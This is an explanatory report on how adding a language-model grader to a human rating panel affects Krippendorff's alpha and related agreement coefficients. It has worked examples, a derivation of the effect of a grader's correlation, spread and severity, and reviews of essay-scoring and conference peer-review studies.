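# How Adding an AI Grader to a Human Panel Changes the Panel's Reliability

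## Panels, raters and the measurement of agreement

Suppose three teachers mark the same essays on a scale from 1 to 6. To measure how closely their marks agree, the school computes an agreement coefficient, which equals 1 when the raters give every essay the same mark and 0 when their marks match no better than chance. The school then adds a fourth rater, a large language model that scores the same essays from the same rubric (the written scoring guide). The coefficient for four raters will usually be higher or lower than the coefficient for three.

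Researchers have made this comparison for student essays, reviews of scientific papers and chatbot answers, and each field has its own words for the same things. In this report, an item is whatever the raters score, and a panel is the group of raters who score the same items. An AI grader is an automated rater, today usually a language model with a rubric. Many papers call it an "LLM judge". An augmented panel is a human panel plus an AI grader.

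A school needs an agreement coefficient because essays have no answer key against which to count each rater's errors. Most chatbot answers have no key either. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that one can check whether code runs, but when the question is how good a reply is, human judgment defines the correct label. A school can still check whether people who work separately arrive at the same scores. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call agreement among independent observers the key to reliability, since it suggests that a score reflects something in the essay that other readers would also find, rather than one marker's quirks.

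Agreement is still only second-best evidence. A teacher who gives the same marks again a month later has shown stability, which is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when different teachers reproduce one another's marks, and a match with a trusted standard would be stronger still. But trusted standards are rare, as the communication scholar Krippendorff notes in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, and where one exists there is little point in collecting human scores. Agreement is also evidence of reliability only if raters do not confer, follow the same written instructions, and have qualifications common enough that one rater could stand in for another. Raters who settle doubtful cases together raise the coefficient without making the data more reproducible. A language model can easily meet the rule against conferring. But most studies are designed to test whether it can stand in for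 a teacher, so treating an augmented panel's coefficient as evidence of reliability assumes part of what is being tested.

### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

The coefficient that turns up most often in this literature is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. When every rater scores every item, Dₒ is easy to get: take each pair of scores that two raters gave to the same item, measure the difference, and average over all such pairs. For Dₑ, do the same with every possible pair of scores in the table, whichever items they belong to, as if someone had shuffled the marks among the essays. How to measure a difference depends on the scale. For unordered categories it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For marks on an even scale,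 where the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 5 to 6, it is the squared difference.

Dividing by Dₑ can make alpha much lower than the raw agreement rate. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six of them. Fourteen of their 20 labels are zeros, and observers who assigned zeros at that rate without looking at the items would match about 56 per cent of the time, so alpha is only 0.095.

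This table shows invented marks from three teachers. The last column adds up the squared differences between the marks of each pair (A and B, A and C, B and C).

| Essay | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |

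Five essays with three pairs each make 15 pairs, and their squared differences sum to 8, so Dₒ = 8/15 = 0.533. Together, the 15 marks form 105 pairs. The sum of the squared differences over these pairs equals the number of marks times the sum of the squared marks, minus the square of the sum of the marks. This is 15 × 160 − 46² = 284, so Dₑ = 284/105 = 2.705. Alpha is 1 − 0.533/2.705 = 0.803.

The AI grader in this example gives every essay exactly one point more than the median of the three teachers' marks.

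| Essay | Teachers A, B, C | AI grader | Squared differences between AI grader and teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 5 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
| 5 | 5, 4, 5 | 6 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |

Each essay now has six pairs of marks instead of three. The old pairs still contribute 8 and the new ones contribute 23, so Dₒ = 31/30 = 1.033. The 20 marks form 190 pairs, whose squared differences sum to 20 × 255 − 67² = 611, which makes Dₑ = 3.216. Alpha for the augmented panel is 1 − 1.033/3.216 = 0.679, a change in agreement of −0.12. (A general formula for the change exists, but the arithmetic above already contains its ingredients: how far the newcomer's marks lie from the others', and how much the newcomer widens the overall spread.)

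Alpha does not show what kind of disagreement caused the drop. The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists among the coefficient's drawbacks that it does not separate systematic bias from random effects, so an erratic grader and a uniformly lenient one can produce the same 0.68. Here, the AI grader's leniency alone caused the drop. Subtracting one point from each of its marks raises alpha for the four raters to 0.853, higher than for the teachers by themselves.

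### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Two older coefficients, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, are reported alongside alpha. Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement between two raters for chance, and Fleiss' kappa extends this correction to larger panels. In their unweighted forms, both treat scores of 3 and 4 as the same level of disagreement as scores of 1 and 6, which is one reason coefficients can give different results for the same grader.

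The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes from a different tradition, the analysis of variance. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out the usual model, in which the score that rater j gives item i is a sum of four parts:

xᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, sᵢ the item's own quality, rⱼ the rater's general severity or leniency, and eᵢⱼ whatever is left over. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items:

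ICC (single rater) = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σᵣ² + σₑ²)

To calculate the ICC for the average of several raters, one divides the rater and leftover variances by the number of raters, because individual errors partly cancel in a mean (the Spearman–Brown formula rests on the same idea). This ICC can be much higher than the single-rater ICC calculated from the same scores. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers rated medical guidelines for a group of diseases that inflame blood vessels. Their mean ICC was 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of the four. If a report gives an ICC of 0.91 without specifying which kind, readers can therefore tell little about how well any two raters agree.

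Reliability can be measured as absolute agreement or as consistency. The formula above measures absolute agreement. Dropping σᵣ² from it gives consistency, which depends only on the ordering and spacing of items, so a rater who is always one point too generous does not lower it. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* bases the choice on how the scores will be used. Consistency is enough for picking the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but selecting faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. The same applies to essays. In the invented table, the AI grader raises every essay's average mark by between 0.17 and 0.33 points without changing the order of the five, which matters only to a pupil just below the pass mark.

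Krippendorff's alpha corresponds to the single-rater ICC. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that the two are the same quantity in the simplest variance model, which has no separate term for rater severity. Enlarging a panel therefore does not by itself raise or lower alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff require any good agreement measure to be independent of the number of observers, contrary to the common belief that agreement gets harder to reach as observers are added. Adding a fourth teacher much like the other three would leave alpha roughly unchanged. So when adding an AI grader changes alpha, apart from sampling noise, the cause is the marks it gave, not the number of raters. Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic that measures the reliability of an average rather than agreement.

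### Adding, replacing and correlating

A paper that reports an AI grader's "agreement with humans" may have run any of three comparisons. They are easy to confuse and can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, as the five essays show.

| Design | Computation | Question it answers | Result for the five essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Alpha for the human panel, then for the same panel plus the AI grader | Does the extra rater make the panel more or less consistent? | 0.80 falls to 0.68 |
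| Replacing | Alpha for the human panel, then with the AI grader in one human's seat | Could the grader do one rater's job without loss of consistency? | 0.80 falls to 0.65, 0.70 or 0.57 when A, B or C leaves |
| Correlating | Correlation between the AI grader's scores and one pooled human score per item | Does the grader rank and space the items as the humans do collectively? | 1.00 |

Adding an AI grader to the panel is the design to use when nobody intends to remove a human rater. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, applied this design to peer review. They computed alpha for the human reviewers of machine-learning conference papers, then examined how it changed when a language model's rating was added.

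Replacing a human rater with a model creates a mixed panel of the same size. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replace each human's labels in turn with the model's and recompute alpha, to see whether the model can pass unnoticed in a group of annotators. Omar and colleagues instead replace one randomly drawn human score per item, which compares the model with a typical annotator and works even if different people scored different items. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used 631 German-language student responses in economics and medicine, each scored by two to five human raters on some of 103 criteria. When the best combination of model and prompt replaced one rater, alpha held steady or rose on 91 of the criteria. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the best of 523 prompt configurations across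 15 models, so a school that picks a single off-the-shelf model and prompt should expect less.

Replacing a teacher with an AI grader tends to change the agreement coefficient more than adding the AI grader to the panel does. When the AI grader joins three teachers, it takes part in three of the six pairs of marks on each essay. When it replaces one of them, it takes part in two of the three pairs, and the coefficient also depends on which teacher was replaced. In the table, the coefficient for the same AI grader ranges from 0.57 to 0.70 depending on the teacher replaced, which is a good reason to distrust a study that reports only one replacement.

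Correlating is the most familiar design and the least informative about the panel. The researcher pools the human scores into one label, such as the median or the majority vote, and compares the AI grader with that label. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) prepares for such a comparison with unusual care.

*Unjamming Deferrals* measures how well three people agree about a chatbot's answers to students' policy questions before it adds the AI grader. Alpha is 0.894 for whether an answer rests on the source documents and 0.687 for whether it is correct. The paper concludes that the human consensus is a stable reference. This is convincing for reliance on the sources but rather generous for correctness, where the three raters were unanimous on only 55.8 per cent of the items.

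Even when a pooled label is stable, a model's correlation with it is hard to interpret. Omar and colleagues note that individual humans disagree with the majority too, so nobody knows what score a competent human would get, and without that ceiling a correlation of 0.8 could be poor or excellent. They add that treating varied human judgments as a single gold standard can overstate what a model can do. The five essays illustrate both problems. The teachers correlate with the median mark at 0.94, 0.87 and 0.97, even though their own marks went into that median, while the AI grader correlates at 1.00. By this measure the AI grader is the best of the four raters, yet adding it to the panel lowered alpha by 0.12.

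### Levels and changes

*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) restates the customary thresholds from Krippendorff's textbook. Scores with an alpha of 0.80 or above are reliable enough to draw conclusions from. Those between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and those below 0.667 count as unreliable. A negative alpha points to raters who systematically score in opposite directions. These thresholds are conventions, and Hughes gives another common guide, which calls everything from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" agreement, but warns that the right cut-off may depend on the context. The augmented panel's 0.68 is just high enough to support tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's thresholds, but counts as substantial agreement under the guide Hughes gives.

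The thresholds for alpha help someone decide whether to rely on a set of scores, but they can't show how one rater changed the panel. In the invented example, adding the AI grader takes alpha out of the top band, yet the teachers' marks are as reproducible as before. Żurawicki and colleagues found an alpha of 0.34 among human peer reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Adding GPT-5 to the pool gave 0.36, and adding DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.14. All three values are far below 0.667, so the reviews were unreliable with or without either model, and the researchers interpreted the values only in comparison with one another. The comparison still shows that GPT-5's ratings agreed with the reviewers' about as well as the reviewers' agreed with each other, while DeepSeek-V3's agreed less.

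A change in alpha can also be easier to estimate than alpha itself. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners of Thai bar-exam essays with language models on only 15 scored units. Alpha for the examiners was 0.36, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71, a range that runs from worse than chance to tentatively usable. When the model Claude replaced one examiner, alpha rose to 0.72, and it rose in 98.8 per cent of random resamples of those 15 units. Both panels scored the same units and shared two examiners, so an unlucky draw of essays would tend to affect both. The study does not show how much of the rise came from adding Claude and how much from removing that particular examiner.

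Agreement is how close different raters' scores for the same item are. The reliability of the average is how closely the panel's mean score would match that of a similar panel scoring the same items. It can be high even when agreement is moderate, as with the four guideline reviewers. Validity is whether the scores measure the quality people care about. No coefficient computed from the scores alone can establish validity, because three teachers and a language model who all mistake length for good argument will agree very well.

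## How one added rater moves the coefficient

In the five-essay example, the AI grader's leniency alone turned a gain in alpha into a loss. A general formula shows how much leniency that takes, and which other habits of a grader have the same effect. It covers the interval version of alpha, which squares the differences between scores, and it needs five quantities:

- m, the number of humans on the panel
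- ρ, the correlation between any two humans' scores
- r, the correlation between the AI grader's scores and each human's
- s, the standard deviation of the AI grader's scores as a multiple of the humans' (a value well below 1 means range compression, the use of only a narrow part of the scale)
- b, the severity difference, meaning the gap between the AI grader's average score and the humans', in human standard deviations

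To simplify the algebra, suppose that the humans all have the same average and the same standard deviation, which we use as the unit, and that everyone scores every item on a long list. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) shows that alpha for such a panel is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same item, so the humans-only alpha is ρ, the correlation between two humans' scores.

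### The derivation

Start with observed disagreement. For any two raters, the average squared difference between their scores for the same item equals the sum of their variances, minus twice their covariance, plus the square of the gap between their means. The covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations. So:

two humans: 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

a human and the AI grader: 1 + s² − 2rs + b²

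The augmented panel has m(m + 1)/2 pairs of raters. The AI grader belongs to m of them, a share of 2/(m + 1), and the remaining share, (m − 1)/(m + 1), consists of two humans. Weighting the two kinds of pair by these shares gives the new observed disagreement:

Dₒ′ = ( 2(m − 1)(1 − ρ) + 2(1 + s² − 2rs + b²) ) / (m + 1)

Expected disagreement, which pairs scores regardless of item, is twice the variance of all the scores together, by an identity that Hughes uses to connect alpha with the analysis of variance. That variance has two parts. One is the average of the raters' own variances, (m + s²)/(m + 1). The other comes from the AI grader's average lying b away from everyone else's, which adds m·b²/(m + 1)². Hence:

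Dₑ′ = 2( m + s² + m·b²/(m + 1) ) / (m + 1)

In the ratio Dₒ′/Dₑ′ the factor 2/(m + 1) cancels, and subtracting the ratio from 1 gives the alpha of the augmented panel:

α′ = ( (m − 1)ρ + 2rs − b²/(m + 1) ) / ( m + s² + m·b²/(m + 1) )

Setting α′ below ρ and multiplying out gives the condition for a fall. Agreement drops exactly when

2rs < ρ(1 + s²) + b²(1 + mρ)/(m + 1)

The left side is twice the AI grader's covariance with a human. The right side is the amount of covariance needed to keep alpha unchanged, and it grows with the severity difference.

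The formula works reasonably well even with only five essays. In that example, the teachers' ρ is 0.80, and the AI grader has r = 0.91, s = 1.04 and b = 1.01. The formula gives 0.67 for these values, and direct calculation gives 0.68. With b set to zero, the formula gives 0.86 and direct calculation gives 0.85.

### Three ways to lower alpha

The table applies the formula to a panel of three humans with ρ = 0.50.

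| AI grader added to the panel | r | s | b | Dₒ′ | Dₑ′ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (humans only) | – | – | – | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.50 |
| Scores like another human | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.50 |
| Random scores with a human spread | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.25 |
| The humans' average score for every item | – | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 0.33 |
| Good correlation, half the spread | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.825 | 1.625 | 0.49 |
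| Human-like ranking, lenient by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.500 | 2.375 | 0.37 |
| Better ranking than any human's | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 2.000 | 0.60 |
| Better ranking, lenient by one standard deviation | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.300 | 2.375 | 0.45 |

The AI grader's correlation with the humans, r, affects alpha only through observed disagreement, because expected disagreement, Dₑ′, does not depend on r. If the grader's scores have the same average and spread as the humans' scores, adding it to a panel of m humans changes alpha by 2(r − ρ)/(m + 1), where ρ is the humans' correlation with each other. With three humans, each 0.1 increase in r raises alpha by 0.05, and alpha stays the same when r equals ρ.

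Suppose each human's score is a signal that all the humans share plus that person's own error. If two humans correlate at ρ, the shared signal makes up a fraction ρ of the variance in each one's scores, and a grader that reported this signal without error would correlate with each human at r = √ρ, or about 0.71 when ρ = 0.50. A grader can exceed this ceiling only by also reproducing some of the humans' individual errors. The invented grader in the five-essay example does so a little, because it copies the teachers' median.

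The grader with r = 0.7 in the table is nearly as good as a grader can be at finding what the three humans have in common. Its ordering agrees with each human's far better than the humans' orderings agree with one another. Yet adding it lowers the panel's alpha from 0.50 to 0.45 if it is lenient by one standard deviation, so a fall in alpha doesn't prove poor judgement. The break-even point for this grader is b = 0.8.

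Adding a grader can also lower alpha much more than it can raise it. Even a grader whose scores follow the shared signal exactly, with the spread most favourable to alpha, raises this panel's alpha only to 0.61. An extremely lenient or severe grader can push alpha below zero, towards −1/m.

Range compression is harder to see, because it can make the raters look closer together. Take the extreme case, a grader that gives every item the humans' average score. It is never very far from anyone. In the table it leaves observed disagreement at exactly 1.000. What it changes is expected disagreement, which falls from 2.000 to 1.500 because a quarter of all the scores are now identical. With s and b at zero the formula reduces to

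α′ = ρ(m − 1)/m

so a constant grader at the human mean shrinks alpha by the factor (m − 1)/m, whatever the humans' own agreement was. If ρ is below 0.50, observed disagreement actually goes down. For ρ = 0.30 and three humans, it drops from 1.40 to 1.20, and alpha drops too, from 0.30 to 0.20. The average distance between raters has shrunk, but the chance benchmark has shrunk by more.

Alpha is 0.33 with the constant grader and 0.25 with one that scores at random with a human spread. Neither grader's scores carry any information about the items, but the random scores add more disagreement, which lowers alpha further.

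Partial compression raises the correlation a grader needs to avoid lowering alpha. With no severity difference, that correlation is ρ(1 + s²)/(2s). At half the humans' spread this is 1.25ρ, or 0.625 in the table, so the grader with r = 0.6 lowers alpha slightly, to 0.49. A grader with twice the humans' spread also needs 1.25ρ. A grader that reports the shared signal exactly can be compressed a good deal without lowering alpha, but not below 0.41 of the humans' spread.

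A severity difference of b raises observed disagreement by 2b²/(m + 1) and expected disagreement by slightly less, m/(m + 1) of that amount. In a panel with any agreement, observed disagreement is the smaller of the two, so a similar addition raises it by a larger proportion and alpha falls. The effect depends on the square of b, so leniency and harshness lower alpha equally, and small gaps lower it only a little. For the grader with human-like ranking, a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation lowers alpha from 0.50 to 0.49, half a standard deviation lowers it to 0.46, and a whole one to 0.37.

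The same accounting exists for two raters. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026) sets out a concordance coefficient that Lin proposed in 1989, which is the correlation multiplied by a penalty for differences in spread and average. In the notation used here:

Lin's coefficient = r × 2s/(1 + s² + b²)

The formula for α′ gives the same value when there is one human and no severity difference. Dropping the penalty leaves ordinary correlation, which does not detect any shift in scale or location, as *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* (2019) points out.

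### What real graders put into the formula

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, supply realistic values. They had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by American school students from 1 to 6. All the models had the same rubric and no example essays. Every model's scores were less spread out than the humans', and the median model's spread was 0.62 times theirs. Of all the models' scores, 97 per cent were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 per cent of the humans'. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1.

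Severity ranged from 0.49 points too harsh to 0.28 points too lenient. The standard deviation of the human scores in this sample works out to 1.06 points, and dividing by it gives values of b from about −0.46 to 0.26. The median rank correlation with the human scores was 0.53.

Rangel and Davalos measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. In a large sample it equals Lin's coefficient, so we can use Lin's formula to check these values. Putting r = 0.53, s = 0.62 and b = 0 into the formula gives 0.475, close to the median model's actual kappa of 0.481.

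Human raters of these essays agree with an alpha of 0.745. Adding a model with the median spread and correlation to a panel of three such humans would lower alpha to about 0.63, or to 0.59 if the model were also as harsh as the harshest one. These figures are approximate because the median correlation, 0.53, is a rank correlation with one recorded human score per essay. For a typical model in this group, most of the loss comes from weak correlation. Raising the correlation to the human level while keeping the model's compressed range would bring alpha to 0.71, whereas stretching its scores to the full human spread would bring alpha only to 0.64.

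Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, not model capacity, limits these scores, but their experiments only partly support this. When they used human-scored essays to remap a single model's scores onto the human scale, kappa reached at most 0.601, even with 400 such essays, which is no better than the best model without remapping. Kappa rose to 0.758, with 100 human-scored essays, when they averaged the three best models and added essay length. Adding length supplies new information rather than changing the scale. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, while the median model's correlated at only 0.42. A grader that doesn't reward length will agree less with people who do, whether or not they should.

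The best closed models may not have this problem. On the first 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a kappa of 0.748, about the same as human raters reach with each other, though the confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 0.85.

Severity mattered more than correlation with human scores among the graders compared in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026). Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. On a panel of three, moving a grader's correlation from one end of that range to the other changes alpha by less than 0.05 if the grader's scores have a human average and spread, while one standard deviation of leniency lowers alpha by 0.13. Two models with similar correlations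 could therefore have quite different effects on a panel's reliability.

Severity is also the least stable of the three properties and the easiest to repair. In all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and a newer model, the newer one was measurably harsher or more lenient, by as much as 133 points. If a school lets its provider upgrade the model, alpha may change even though the teachers and rubric have not. But 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the correctable error. The correction removed the constant offset but not each model's disagreements with the humans about individual essays.

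### Panel size

One added rater has less effect on alpha in a larger panel. The table shows the share of rater pairs that include the AI grader, and the resulting alpha for three of the graders above, with ρ = 0.50 in every case.

| Humans (m) | Share of pairs if the grader joins, 2/(m + 1) | Share if it replaces one human, 2/m | Constant grader joins | Lenient grader joins (r = 0.5, b = 1) | Better-ranking grader joins (r = 0.7, b = 0) |
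|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 18% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Replacing a human with the AI grader needs no separate formula. If the humans are interchangeable, replacing one of three leaves two humans and the grader, the same panel as in the first row. Alpha is 0.33 when a constant grader joins three humans and 0.25 when it replaces one of them.

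Omar and colleagues derive the replacement result for any distance measure, not just squared differences. On a panel of k raters, observed disagreement changes by 2/k times the gap between model–human and human–human disagreement, and for larger panels the change in alpha shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. Their test therefore allows a smaller loss of agreement as the panel grows. A fixed tolerance of, say, 0.05 would be strict for three annotators but would pass almost any model on a panel of thirty.

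Panel size changes how far alpha moves but rarely the direction. If the AI grader is as severe as the humans on average, the number of humans, m, doesn't affect whether alpha falls. If their severity differs, the difference can be slightly larger in a larger panel before alpha falls. The grader with r = 0.7 can be 0.80 standard deviations too lenient before it lowers the alpha of three humans, and 0.86 before it lowers that of ten. Only a grader between those two values would lower alpha for the small panel and raise it for the large one.

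Raw changes in alpha are hard to compare across studies with different panel sizes. A constant grader can lower alpha by 0.05 on a panel of ten, but would lower it by 0.25 on a panel of two. Judging which of two models did worse therefore first requires knowing how many humans scored each item in each study.

### When the assumptions fail

Real humans also differ in severity, and the assumption that they are equally severe matters most. If the three humans still correlate at 0.50, but one is half a standard deviation harsher than the middle one and another is half a standard deviation more lenient, their alpha falls from 0.50 to 0.36. Adding an AI grader that ranks no better than they do (r = 0.5) but scores at their average level raises alpha to 0.41. This increase comes only from the grader's moderate severity. When panel members disagree about how strict to be, an increase in alpha can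 therefore be as misleading as a decrease.

The formula still holds when the human graders' scores have unequal spreads, provided the unit is the square root of the humans' average variance, ρ is their average covariance divided by that variance, and rs is the AI grader's average covariance with them in the same unit. The figures for the five essays above use these averages. Because alpha uses only the average of the AI grader's covariances with the humans, it doesn't show whether the grader agrees closely with one human and poorly with another.

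When scores are missing, adding an AI grader can also change which items the coefficient covers, which is easy to miss. Krippendorff's procedure drops any item with a single score, because there is nothing to compare it with. One of the twelve items in his worked example has just one score, a 3 from observer B. An AI grader that scores everything would give that item a second score and bring it into the calculation. Alpha would then cover twelve items with the grader and eleven without it, so part of the difference between the two values would come from the extra item. Computing both values on only the items that at least two humans scored avoids this problem.

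Hughes shows that the usual estimate of alpha is too low in small samples, by up to nearly 10 per cent for 16 items and four raters, and by about 30 per cent for four items and 16 raters. But the bias is almost the same before and after a rater is added, so it mostly cancels when the two alphas are compared. With only five items, going from three raters to four changes the expected estimate by roughly 0.005 if the true alpha stays at 0.50.

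Ordinal scales are the most awkward case because ordinal alpha measures the distance between two scores by counting how many scores in the data lie between them. A new rater therefore adds scores and also changes the distances between existing ones. In Krippendorff's example, 13 of the 40 usable scores are 2s, and the squared distance between a 1 and a 3 is about 506. Adding a grader that gave all twelve items a 2 would more than double that squared distance. Two humans who had scored an item 1 and 3 would then count as further apart, even though their scores hadn't changed.

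The formula is only a rough guide for such data, but it can still rule out explanations. Żurawicki and colleagues, who use ordinal alpha, had nearly four human reviewers per ICLR paper and an alpha of 0.34. By the formula, adding a grader that gave every paper the reviewers' average score would lower alpha to about 0.25, and adding one that gave random scores with the reviewers' spread would lower it to about 0.20. Adding DeepSeek-V3 lowered it to 0.14, which suggests that the model not only correlated weakly with the reviewers but also scored more harshly or leniently than they did, or spread its scores unusually widely.

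## Language models added to conference review panels

Machine-learning conferences send each submission to several reviewers, who read it separately and give it an overall rating. ICLR has published these ratings for years, so much of the evidence on added AI graders comes from its submissions. Some conferences already add a model to the panel. AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave every main-track submission an AI-written review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses in which the AI reviews scored higher than the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey doesn't show how adding an AI rating would affect the panel's agreement, because a review can help authors even if its rating agrees with nobody else's.

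### Five models and 1,000 papers

Żurawicki and colleagues measured that directly. For each year from 2021 to 2025, they drew 100 papers from ICLR and 100 from NeurIPS, a conference of similar size. Half of the papers had been accepted and half rejected, and human reviewers had written 3,910 reviews, about 3.9 per paper. Each of five models then reviewed every paper: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, two small open-weight models (Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5), and OpenReviewer, a small model fine-tuned on real conference reviews.

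The models received the text of each paper and one prompt, with no example reviews. The main prompt listed the rating labels the conference used that year. The researchers computed ordinal alpha with and without each model, separately for each year because the rating scales kept changing. The table gives five-year averages, with the smallest and largest yearly changes in alpha.

| Added to the panel | ICLR alpha | Yearly changes, ICLR | NeurIPS alpha | Yearly changes, NeurIPS |
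|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (humans only) | 0.34 | – | 0.24 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.15 to −0.10 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.21 | −0.23 to −0.09 | 0.14 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.22 | −0.22 to −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.32 | −0.05 to +0.02 | 0.22 | −0.06 to +0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.00 to +0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 to +0.08 |

Adding DeepSeek-V3, Gemma or Qwen lowered agreement in all ten conference years. OpenReviewer made little difference, and GPT-5 left agreement about the same or slightly higher. By Żurawicki and colleagues' own figures, GPT-5 lowered alpha at NeurIPS by 0.001 in both 2023 and 2024, although they write that it raised agreement there in all five years. Most of its average gain at NeurIPS comes from 2022, when alpha among the human reviewers was at its lowest (0.18) and adding GPT-5 raised it to 0.25. At ICLR, GPT-5 raised alpha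 every year, by 0.004 to 0.027.

The study gives no confidence intervals for these values, and each yearly alpha is based on only 100 papers. This matters little for DeepSeek-V3, because the drop from adding it is large and steady, but it does matter for GPT-5. The average gain from adding GPT-5 at ICLR, 0.016, is much smaller than the year-to-year variation in the effect of adding Gemma or Qwen.

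### Where the agreement went

The fall in alpha caused by DeepSeek-V3 at first looks like the effect of a grader that favours one score. A grader that gave every paper the reviewers' average score would leave ICLR alpha at about 0.25, but one that gave every paper a score 1.2 human standard deviations higher would lower it to 0.14, the value observed with DeepSeek-V3. Żurawicki and colleagues give much the same explanation, describing DeepSeek-V3 as a near-constant reviewer that prefers the score 8. It gave an 8 to 59 per cent of papers, while human reviewers gave an 8 in 10 per cent of their reviews.

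The full distribution of ratings doesn't support this. DeepSeek-V3 also gave 15 per cent of the papers a 2, a score human reviewers gave about 1 per cent of the time. Its ratings averaged 6.6 with a standard deviation of 2.2, against 5.4 and 1.6 for the humans. So it was lenient by about 0.75 human standard deviations, and its ratings were 1.4 times as spread out. (A grader that always gave an 8 would have been lenient by 1.65 standard deviations and would have cut alpha to about 0.07.) With DeepSeek-V3's actual mean and spread, the formula gives an alpha of 0.14 only if the model's correlation with the reviewers was close to zero.

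The next table applies the same calculation to the other models. The fourth column shows what ICLR alpha would have been if the model had kept its own mean and spread but correlated with each reviewer as well as the reviewers did with one another. The last column shows the correlation that would account for the actual alpha.

| Rater | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Alpha with a human-level correlation | Actual alpha | Implied correlation with each reviewer |
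|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | 1.6 | – | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 0.14 | about 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.21 | about 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.22 | about 0.2 |
| OpenReviewer | 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.34 | 0.32 | about 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | about 0.4 |

Three of the models were lenient by more than a point, but this and their unusual spreads explain only about a quarter of the loss from DeepSeek-V3 and around half of the loss from Gemma and Qwen. The rest comes from the models favouring different papers from the human reviewers. Żurawicki and colleagues suggest that score normalisation, which gives a model's ratings the same distribution as the humans', would be necessary before these three could replace human reviewers. It wouldn't be sufficient, because by the formula, normalised ratings from DeepSeek-V3, Gemma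 and Qwen would still lower ICLR alpha from 0.34 to roughly 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28 respectively.

GPT-5's implied correlation with a reviewer is about 0.38, slightly above the 0.34 between two reviewers. Żurawicki and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's ratings are more consistent with the panel than another human's would be, and these numbers support that by a small margin. A grader that reported exactly what the reviewers have in common would correlate with each of them at about 0.59 and, if its ratings had the same spread as theirs, would raise alpha to about 0.44. GPT-5 achieved about a sixth of that increase in alpha.

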